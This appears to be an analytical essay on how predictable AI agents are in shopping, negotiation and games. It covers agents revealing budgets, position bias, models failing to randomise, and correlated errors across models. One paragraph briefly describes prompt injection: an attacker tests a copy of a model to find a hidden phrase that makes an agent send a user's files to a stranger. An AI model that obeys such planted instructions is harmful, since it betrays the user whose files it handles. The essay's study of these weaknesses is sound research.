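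Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Many revealed them anyway when the seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then made offers close to that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. This happened mostly when the budget was above retail, and not with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini or o3. A seller who knew that a certain model reveals its budget when asked could profit from that alone.

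They also compared agents of unequal ability, using 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The baseline paired two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price paid, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | DeepSeek-R1 | 1% to 2% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weaker model | 7% to 14% lower |

A 14% lower price can wipe out most of a seller's profit. Suppose an item costs the seller $75 and would have sold for $94. At 14% less it sells for about $81, and the profit falls from $19 to about $6. Payments in these 39 cases averaged about $1.4 million because some of the products were property, so the percentages mainly reflect the most expensive items.

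The experiment doesn't show that the stronger agents won by forecasting the weaker ones, since DeepSeek-R1 may simply have argued better. But weak bargaining that follows the same pattern each time is worth forecasting, whatever its cause.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with people's own belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 employees $100 each, and an agent interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers and haggled for a week without human help. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and in the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

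In one of the all-Opus markets, people actually exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. Anthropic found that, among items that sold in more than one market, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

### Testing a copy of the agent

A trader can't run a rival's program to see what it will do, because the rival keeps it secret. The trader sees only the program's orders, mixed in with everyone else's, much as the dealers in Kyle's model see only the total of all orders. A test order costs money and may move the price.

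A seller who wants to know what a shopping agent will do can usually query the model it runs on for a few cents. A negotiator can rehearse against the other side's model a thousand times before the negotiation starts. Fortune (2026) reports that brands can already buy tools that simulate how language models read their websites.

A seller's copy of the model lacks the agent's instructions, its record of earlier purchases and its user's tastes. How much this matters depends on the instructions. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favoured the same positions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them somewhat less. Rank and badges also still affected the agents' choices when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. In these tests, a seller who guessed the prompt slightly wrong would still have made a good forecast.

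Telling the agent that its user was price-sensitive and that it should ignore position made a much larger difference. Under the ordinary prompt, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a purchase by about 20%. Under the new prompt, the same cut raised them by 81% with Claude Sonnet 4, 101% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% with GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" badge had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 under the new prompt. A copy therefore predicts agents with default settings better than it predicts agents whose owners have given them firm preferences.

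Testing also takes more trials when the effect is small. For a product that agents choose 25% of the time, distinguishing a gain of 2.7 percentage points from chance takes about 2,000 trials before the change and 2,000 after. At a cent each, these trials cost $40, still a trivial amount for most sellers.

### How long until the owner changes something?

A trader who buys an underpriced share raises its price, but a seller who gets an agent to buy a product by moving it to the top row doesn't change how the agent chooses next time, because its model, prompt and tools stay the same. The pattern lasts until the agent's owner notices a loss, works out that the agent caused it and finds a change that helps, and the owner may fail at any of these steps.

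Participants in Project Deal mostly didn't notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank the results, 17 preferred their Opus market and 11 their Haiku one. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have preferred Opus about one time in six. No real money depended on the mixed markets, and people may watch more carefully when it does.

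Giving agents different instructions didn't help much either. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but after Anthropic accounted for those participants' higher asking prices, this had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. Telling shopping agents to ignore product position also did little.

Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiments in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose from the top row more often. By contrast, an opportunity in the trading races on the London exchange lasts microseconds.

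Behaviour changed suddenly when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release during the study. The preview had slightly disfavoured the top row, and the release favoured it. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 points. The shop existed only in the experiment, so no seller's profits could have prompted the update. A seller's forecast can therefore be reliable for months and then fail overnight for reasons unrelated to competition. The seller then has to test the new model, which costs a few dollars.

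### Users who pay for predictability

Most work that people give to agents involves no opponent. If an agent sorts a company's invoices, the person who most wants to forecast its behaviour is the user, who can then check less of its work.

Suppose checking an invoice costs $2 of someone's time and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs $50. If the agent is right with probability p, leaving an invoice unchecked costs (1 − p) × $50 on average, so checking is worthwhile only if p is below 96%. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the user checks every invoice, at $2 each. With one that is right 99% of the time, the user checks none and loses an average of 50 cents per invoice, so the user should be willing to pay up to $1.50 more per invoice for the second agent. An agent that made errors 10% of the time, but only on invoices in foreign currencies, would also be worth more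 than the first, because the user would know which invoices to check.

Developers have an incentive to supply this reliability, since few people would let an agent that overspends make payments for them, and newer models are more reliable. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to stay within a budget or buy a certain colour or brand, failures fell with successive releases and were close to zero in the latest models. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above their budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

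An agent can be reliable for its user without becoming easier to exploit. One that always buys the cheapest product meeting its user's requirements is very easy to forecast, but a seller can act on the forecast only by cutting the price. An agent that reliably favours the top row of a product list, however, can cost its user money.

The two kinds of predictability can be hard to separate in practice. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how strongly each model responds to position, price, ratings and badges. Buyers could use the dashboards to choose an agent, and sellers could use them to decide which listings to change.

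An agent doing ordinary work can also attract an attacker, who may hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If a certain phrase reliably makes a model send files to a stranger, the attacker can find it by testing a copy of the model. The owner could then lose far more than the price of a small purchase such as a desk pad, and so has a stronger reason to respond.

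### Will more shopping agents mean more pressure to adapt?

The profit from exploiting shopping agents grows with the number of purchases they make, while the cost of finding out how they choose stays roughly the same. At a profit of 28 cents a purchase, a seller recovers the cost of a $4 test after 15 purchases, and of a $10,000 campaign after about 35,000. As agents do more of the shopping, sellers will probably search harder and find subtler habits. According to Fortune, Target, Walmart and Etsy are already investing in product data and content designed for AI agents.

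Retail traffic from AI agents currently looks small. Nova Analytics, which sells software to Amazon merchants, reports in *AI shoppers arrive ready to buy but rarely close the sale online* (2026) that AI agent platforms send Etsy less than 1% of its traffic. It also cites an Adobe figure that visits to retailers from AI services rose 393% in a year, and reports that 49% of shoppers would let an agent complete a purchase.

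More exploitation also means larger losses, which might push owners to respond. If each user overpays by 50 cents on 20 purchases a year, no individual will spend an afternoon fixing a $10 problem. But if ten million people use the same agent, together they lose $100 million a year, and its developer could end those losses with a single update. The developer doesn't bear them, though, and has a commercial reason to act only if customers choose between agents partly by how well the agents shop. Project Deal's participants could hardly tell a good negotiator from a poor one. The pressure to adapt may therefore depend on outsiders who measure the agents and publish the results, as Buecheler and colleagues did.

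Some evidence suggests that agents can improve. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, but Allouah and colleagues found that upgraded models made fewer such mistakes. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected agents' choices mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before answering. An owner may therefore be able to reduce position bias by paying for more computation.

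If owners do respond, the effect on predictability will depend on what the agent is used for. A shopping agent that learns to ignore badges and position will choose by price and quality, and so be easier for everyone to forecast. A negotiating agent that stops revealing its budget will be harder for the other side to forecast. Neither improvement requires the agent to act at random, as best play in matching pennies does.

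## Can AI agents randomise when being predictable costs them?

A shopping agent that always buys the cheapest suitable product is predictable, but this doesn't hurt its owner. In other jobs, people can exploit any habit. If a tax office audits the same kind of return every year, people learn which returns they can falsify, and if a shop always holds its sale in the first week of January, customers learn to wait for it. An agent doing such work has to choose the right probabilities, such as auditing one return in ten, and then act on them so that nobody can predict which return it will audit next. It can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the other.

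Language models seem well suited to the second step, because they pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities they have just calculated. But the result is less random when most of the probability is on one token. If a model gives "heads" a probability of 99.9%, it will produce heads nearly every time.

### A prize that should change nothing

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two steps separately on six language models. (This is Joshua Foster of Ivey Business School, not the co-author of the theorem about rational players.) The first test was a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. With a base prize of $100 and a top prize of $800, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first.

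| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then expects 100p + 200(1 − p) dollars from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) dollars from Right. These are equal only if p is one half, and otherwise Column can gain by always playing the better one. Neither expression includes Row's $800, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time however large its own prize is. The $800 instead changes how often Column plays Left. Row's two actions have the same expected payoff only if Column plays Left one time in eight, or one time in k when the top prize is k times the base.

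People get this wrong too. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt with the same ratio of prizes, 96% of the people playing Row chose Top.

Foster tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The commercial models are smaller members of their families, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. Each decision was made in a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and labelled the actions with neutral letters. Foster varied the letters and their order across 12 versions of the prompt. The payoffs were in hypothetical dollars.

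When the prize was highest and the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. A Column player who knows this plays Right and earns nearly $200 a round, compared with $150 in equilibrium.

The models differed more when they played Column. They should have played Left 12.5% of the time, but Gemini 3.8 Flash never did and Nemotron did 47% of the time. As Column, Gemini typically predicted in its replies that the big prize would attract Row, and chose Right to exploit that. As Row, it typically assumed that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. Two Gemini agents playing each other would usually end up at Top and Right, where Row earns $100 but could have earned $200 by playing Bottom.

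### Working out the mix and then picking one action

Foster read 68 of the replies in full. In all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then chose a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and went on, "But since I have to pick one". In several replies, the model playing Column chose Right because Right had the larger share of the mix. But if Column always plays Right, Row can switch to Bottom and earn $200 a round, compared with $187.50 in equilibrium.

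Picking one action is defensible in a single game. In equilibrium, Row's two actions have the same expected payoff, so a player who expects the opponent to randomise at equilibrium rates loses nothing by choosing either one. Foster also didn't prompt the models to randomise or to earn as much as possible. Picking one action becomes a problem when many owners use the same model, because an opponent who has met a few of these agents can forecast the others. The agents don't consider this when they reason about their own one-time game.

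Averages can hide predictable choices. When the top prize is only twice the base, the game is symmetrical, and every model playing Row chose Top about half the time, as it would with perfect mixing. But Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time. The split was even only because Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts. Anyone who could see the prompt could forecast almost every reply, though someone who knew only the game could do no better than chance.

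### Told the odds, the models pick the favourite

Foster's second task had no opponent or prize. The prompt offered two letters and told the model to choose one of them with a stated probability, which was one of nine values from 1% to 99%. With reasoning on, four of the six models never chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna chose it 6 times in 960 and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840, whereas following the stated probabilities would have produced it about 17% of the time.

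The size of the errors fits this behaviour. A model that always picks the more likely option is off by 1 percentage point at a target of 1%, by 10 at 10%, by 25 at 25% and by 33.3 at one third, and by the same amounts at the four targets above one half. Even if it matched the 50% target exactly, its average error over the nine targets would be 15.4 points. The six models had average errors between 15.5 and 18.7 points.

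*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same thing in Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models, so the problem isn't confined to small models. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models nearly always answered "0". When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, it gave that answer in 2 of 100 calls.

Raising the temperature, a setting that spreads a model's probabilities more evenly, has not reliably fixed this. Yang and Zhang set Gemini's temperature to the maximum and saw essentially no change. In Foster's tests on immediate answers, higher temperatures made some models' choices more varied, but pushed them towards 50:50 whatever the right mix was. Gemma 4's share of Left at the highest prize rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the correct 12.5%.

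Showing a model its earlier choices replaces one pattern with another. Foster had each model make ten 50:50 decisions in a row while able to see its earlier choices. Five of the six chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, an even split that occurs in only about a quarter of runs of ten fair coin tosses. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would be right 80% to 99% of the time and, at $1 a round, would win an average of 60 to 98 cents per round.

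Yang and Zhang also tested models on games. In one, the model heads a startup choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, while an incumbent tries to make the same choice. The startup earns $10 million if it alone picks luxury, $15 million if it alone picks affordable, and nothing if the choices match. Picking luxury with 60% probability earns an average of $6 million whatever the incumbent does, since 60% of 10 and 40% of 15 are both 6. In the published transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the incumbent would expect the $15 million choice and block it, so it chose luxury. An incumbent with access to the same model could ask it the same question, choose luxury and leave the startup with nothing.

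### Where the narrowness comes from

To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to continue text. They then train it to follow instructions by showing it good replies and rewarding replies that people or other programs prefer. The model loses much of its randomness in this later training.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer when asked for a random whole number, without drawing any samples. In all 15 pairs of models compared, the instruction-trained version was further from uniform than its base. For numbers up to 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform rose from 13.5% to 96.6% in one small Gemma model, close to the maximum possible. With the start of the answer already filled in, the trained version put essentially all its probability on 17. Discarding unlikely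 tokens when the model replies, a common setting, added little to this narrowness, so it comes mostly from the model's own probabilities.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) measured how much being predictable hurts models in games. It compared Llama 3.1 base models with four instruction-trained versions at two sizes. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beat the most likely one. The program didn't know which move the model would draw, so a model that gave each move a probability of one third would have broken even on average. In a second game, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched the most likely one. The scores are wins minus losses per 100 rounds.

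| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8 billion parameters | Rock-paper-scissors, 70 billion | Hide and seek, 8 billion | Hide and seek, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mixing | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Trained on example replies only | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Meta's released chat version | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

Base models were also exploitable, but less so than the chat versions. The larger chat version lost 67% of its rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Real opponents rarely see a model's probabilities, but anyone who can query a copy of the model many times can estimate them, as sellers can with shopping agents.

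Preference training could produce this effect quite directly. In a common version, the training rewards replies that score well and penalises departures from the starting model. If the starting model gives a reply the probability π₀, the reply's score is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the training pulls the model towards

new probability, proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β).

Suppose a model starts at 50:50 between "heads" and "tails", and graders happen to score "heads" higher by β. Training moves the split to 73:27, or to 95:5 if the gap is 3β. Graders score one reply at a time, and a single reply can't show whether the split is even, so the score doesn't reward keeping it even.

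Preference training can't be the whole explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) follows the OLMo-2 models, whose developers release every training stage. The share of probability on the wrong answers was 24% for the base model, 32% after training on example replies, 41% after preference training and 44% after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The loss therefore began before preference training. The same gap appeared in a Mistral model whose developers mention no preference training in its public description. When developers gave a base model much more training on code without instructions, its sampling didn't get worse. Learning to give one good reply to each request seems to narrow a model's choices, and preference training narrows them further.

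Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could state probabilities even when it failed to sample from them. It gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked to draw from a 70:30 split. When asked to write out the probabilities instead, it was off by about 3% on average across five such tasks.

### Programs that learned to bluff

Other kinds of AI program randomise very well. In 2017, Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. The professionals compared notes in the evenings, looking for habits to exploit, and still lost. DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, also beat professionals at the two-player game around the same time, and in 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games.

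These programs learned by playing against themselves. After each practice hand, the program works out how much more each alternative action would have earned, adds this to running totals, and plays the actions with higher totals more often. Any habit loses money, because the opponent is a copy that learns from the same hands. If the program bets half the pot on the last card, the opponent pays half a pot to call for a chance to win one and a half pots, so calling breaks even when a quarter of such bets are bluffs. The copy learns to exploit any other share of bluffs, which pushes the program towards a quarter.

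During this training, the two copies may cycle around the equilibrium, as perfect-memory learners do in matching pennies. But in two-player zero-sum games, the average of all their play moves steadily closer to the equilibrium. Libratus therefore started from the stored average, and ordinary software drew its actions at random. That guarantee does not hold with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

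Later programs used self-play in other games with hidden information. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, reached expert level at Stratego, a board game in which each side hides its pieces' ranks. But self-play can still leave a program with weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by steering it into positions it had rarely met in training.

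Unlike language-model agents, the poker programs were trained in a way that penalised predictable play, and they had a random number generator from the start. Each program could also play only one game, with fixed rules and a clear score, so Libratus could not have been used to negotiate a price.

### Lending the model a coin

A language-model agent can also have a random number generator. Foster repeated both tasks with a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. The prompt mentioned that the tool was available and left the model to decide whether and how to use it. For example, a model aiming to choose the named letter 25% of the time could choose it whenever the number was below 0.25.

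To measure how much an opponent could still gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one half to pick the opponent's best single action, and measured what that action earned against the other half. The gain is a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both seats and all prizes.

| Model | Error on stated probabilities, without and with the tool (points) | Row decisions at the top prize in which it used the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with it |
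|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | 98% | 26% | −1.5% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 80% | 24% | 3.7% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4, 1.4 | 55% | 22% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 38% | 16% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6, 0.9 | 1% | 24% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 92% | 56% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the models carried out stated probabilities almost exactly. Even perfect play would show an error of about 1.3 points for the three open models and 2.5 for the commercial ones, because the number of trials was limited.

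In the game, the models failed for different reasons. Gemma 4 was able to randomise, and used the tool in every one of its 4,320 stated-probability decisions, but it hardly ever did so as Row at the top prize, where it still chose Top 99% of the time. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but mixed with the wrong probabilities. As Column, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%, so a Row player who always chose Top would earn about $314 a round, compared with $187.50 in equilibrium.

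The difference between the two commercial models in the top rows and the other models is less certain than it looks. Luna's estimated gain is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, and it is not statistically different from zero only because Foster collected 10 replies to each prompt from the commercial models and 40 from the others. The opponent was also a calculation on recorded replies, so a rival that played the models over many rounds and adapted to them might gain more.

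Part of the improvement may come from mentioning the random-number tool rather than from using it, since the mention hints that randomness could be useful. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) gave models a ready-made random move in each round of a game where choosing at random is the best defence. The stronger models used the random move mainly when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium, and the weaker ones stayed predictable whatever the prompt said.

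A model can also generate randomness without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it. For rock-paper-scissors, a model might write "k7Qz", add the characters' standard codes (107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365), divide by 3 and use the remainder, 2, to pick scissors.

The method works because adding the characters' codes together reduces bias. Suppose each code is odd 60% of the time, independently of the others. With one character, the chance of an odd total is 10 percentage points away from 50%. With two characters it is 2 points away, and with five it is less than 0.02 points away. Misaki and Akiba found that the method brought models closer to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and task, cutting the gap by 51% to 99%. In the exception, the ordinary prompt already matched the target almost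 perfectly. Against ten rock-paper-scissors bots designed to exploit patterns, a model using the method broke even on average, while a model choosing moves without it lost consistently.

Jang and colleagues reported that step-by-step sampling instructions barely helped GPT-4o, one of the models that Misaki and Akiba had improved. The results probably differ because Jang's instructions relied on a single random number produced by the model, and GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when picking a number between 1 and 100. Misaki and Akiba's method uses a long string, which has many characters to average over, though small models often get the arithmetic wrong. In the games against bots, the model also couldn't see its earlier moves, which kept it from falling into the alternating pattern that Foster's models showed when they could see theirs.

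Agents built on language models therefore lack, by default, both a source of randomness and the tendency to use one. A source of randomness is very easy to add. An owner who knows the right mix of actions can write it into the prompt and supply a randomising tool, as Foster suggests, or ask the model for its probabilities and have ordinary software make the draw.

The second step doesn't help an owner whose agent has the wrong probabilities, and working out the right ones may take something like the poker programs' training. Meanwhile, models are becoming useful for building opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model wrote a rock-paper-scissors program that forecasts rivals' moves from their last few and estimates how they are forecasting its own. Those forecasts would give it no advantage on average against a rival that chooses each move independently and with equal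 probability.

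## Does shared training make many AI agents act like a few?

In Foster's lopsided version of matching pennies, six models from five companies all chose the same action at least 95% of the time when the prize was highest. Developers train their models on much the same public text and by similar methods, so similar habits are not very surprising. These habits matter because competition depends on the number of separate decisions, as with the ten insiders who agreed to trade as one. If agents that run on the same or similar models tend to choose alike, a thousand of them may compete as if there were only a few.

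### From a thousand agents to about three

Suppose N agents each choose A with probability p and B otherwise. If we count A as 1 and B as 0, the variance of one agent's choice is σ² = p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between two agents' choices, which is 0 if the choices are independent and 1 if the agents always choose alike.

If the agents choose independently, their variances simply add up, so the number who pick A has variance Nσ². If they are correlated, each agent also shares a covariance of rσ² with each of the N − 1 others, and the variance becomes

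Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ².

The share of agents who pick A is that number divided by N, so its variance is smaller by a factor of N²:

variance of the share = (σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

For M independent agents, the variance of the share would be σ²/M. The effective number of agents is the M that makes the two equal:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, because people who live on the same street tend to answer alike.

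Suppose 1,000 agents each choose between options A and B with equal odds, so σ² = 0.25. If they choose independently, the share that picks A has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If r = 0.3, the last bracket in the variance is 300.7 and the standard deviation rises to 27 points. The effective number is then 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation r | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | Most that any number is worth |
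|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last column is 1/r. When r is 0.3 or higher, ten agents provide most of the independence that a crowd of any size could have. Pairs of agents in a real crowd won't all have the same correlation, but if every agent has the same odds, the formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs.

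### Two people forecast the same crowd

A correlation of 0.3 could arise as follows. All 1,000 agents run on one model and face a new choice every day. On half the days, something in the situation leads the model to pick A with probability 77%, and on the other half with probability 23%. Each agent draws its answer independently. Over many days every agent picks A half the time, but on any one day either about 770 or about 230 agents pick it.

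A forecaster who can't query the model or tell the two kinds of day apart does best to forecast 500, and is wrong by about 270 every day. A second forecaster, who can query the model and knows what the agents will see, sends it the day's situation 100 times, at a cent per query, and counts the As.

| | 1,000 independent coin-tossers | 1,000 agents on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in forecasting the share, without the model | 1.6 points | 27 points |
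| Typical error after 100 queries | 1.6 points | About 4 points |
| One agent's choice guessed correctly, without the model | 50% | 50% |
| One agent's choice guessed correctly after 100 queries | 50% | 77% |

Shared training makes individual agents easier to forecast for someone who can query the model, but it makes their combined behaviour harder to forecast without that access. Querying the model helps less if the agents have different instructions or records, because no single prompt can represent them all.

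The formula also doesn't describe how the swings are distributed across days. The correlation is still 0.3 if the agents toss fair coins on 70% of days and all make the same choice on the other 30%. An outsider would then forecast the total almost perfectly on most days and be wrong by 500 on the rest.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

Most of the evidence on how large r is for real models concerns questions with right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

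| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the fitted rate of agreement on errors is 60% for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer in 99.9% of cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

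Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the accuracy effect. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same error. But if the effect is mostly real, better models will make a population of agents more uniform, even when the agents come from competing companies.

The same thing happened with judgements that have no answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably so weak that any sensible recruiter would reject them, so the comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect of sharing models.

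Forecasts of real events are closer to what traders do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

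The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since the questions closed between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. This check misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen, but it suggests that obvious leaks didn't produce the result.

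I worry more about how the error is defined. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors, since the outcome is the same for both. So a high correlation among the three models partly reflects unexpected outcomes, which would also correlate the errors of three sensible people. Spiro compares the figure with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research, which may not have measured errors in the same way.

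Those three models are old, and newer ones don't look more independent. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compares estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite of how strongly various factors affect an outcome in a regression. Over 34 estimates, the errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.96 and 0.99. Much of this seems to come from the models all mistaking a factor's plain association with the outcome for its effect when the other factors are held fixed, which is what a regression measures. The two can differ a lot. For example, children with bigger feet read better, but mostly because they are older. After the analysis removed the part of the error that lies along this difference, the correlations fell on real data, where the factors overlap, but stayed high in a randomised stress test.

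### Thirty copies and ten traders

As expected, copies of one model are more alike than different models are. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

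Their method separates the two kinds of error in the imaginary crowd above, which here are the model's average error on a question, shared by all copies, and the random scatter around it. For a given question, the copies' errors were uncorrelated, as independent draws should be. But the shared part made up about 91% of the variance in the typical model, so thirty copies gave only as much information as 1.1 independent estimates. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas thirty answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

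Debate made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. Three rounds shrank the spread within a team by 93% but barely changed the shared error. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, which makes thirty agents worth about 1.7 independent ones. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič say their data can't identify the cause of the rest, which might be similar training text or something about the questions.

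In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, trade on the answers to questions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and a formula raised an answer's price as agents bought it. An agent saw the price and bought an answer only if its stated confidence in that answer was higher than the price. Each agent started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so agents that were often right gained influence.

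The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. That gap is within the margin of error, so the market seems to have added nothing. Adding traders didn't help either, as accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents.

Begin and colleagues blame the correlation between copies on preference training, which also makes models worse at randomising. Their best evidence comes from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after that step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so its developers are unlikely to want to undo the step.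 Even without such training, copies of Llama correlated at 0.36, which limits their effective number to 2.8 however many copies there are.

They also tried several ways to make the agents differ:

- Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%.
- Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut it from 0.60 to 0.44 at no measurable cost.
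- Using different models brought it to 0.40. Even if every agent in a huge crowd ran on its own model, a correlation of 0.40 would make the crowd worth only 2.5 forecasters.

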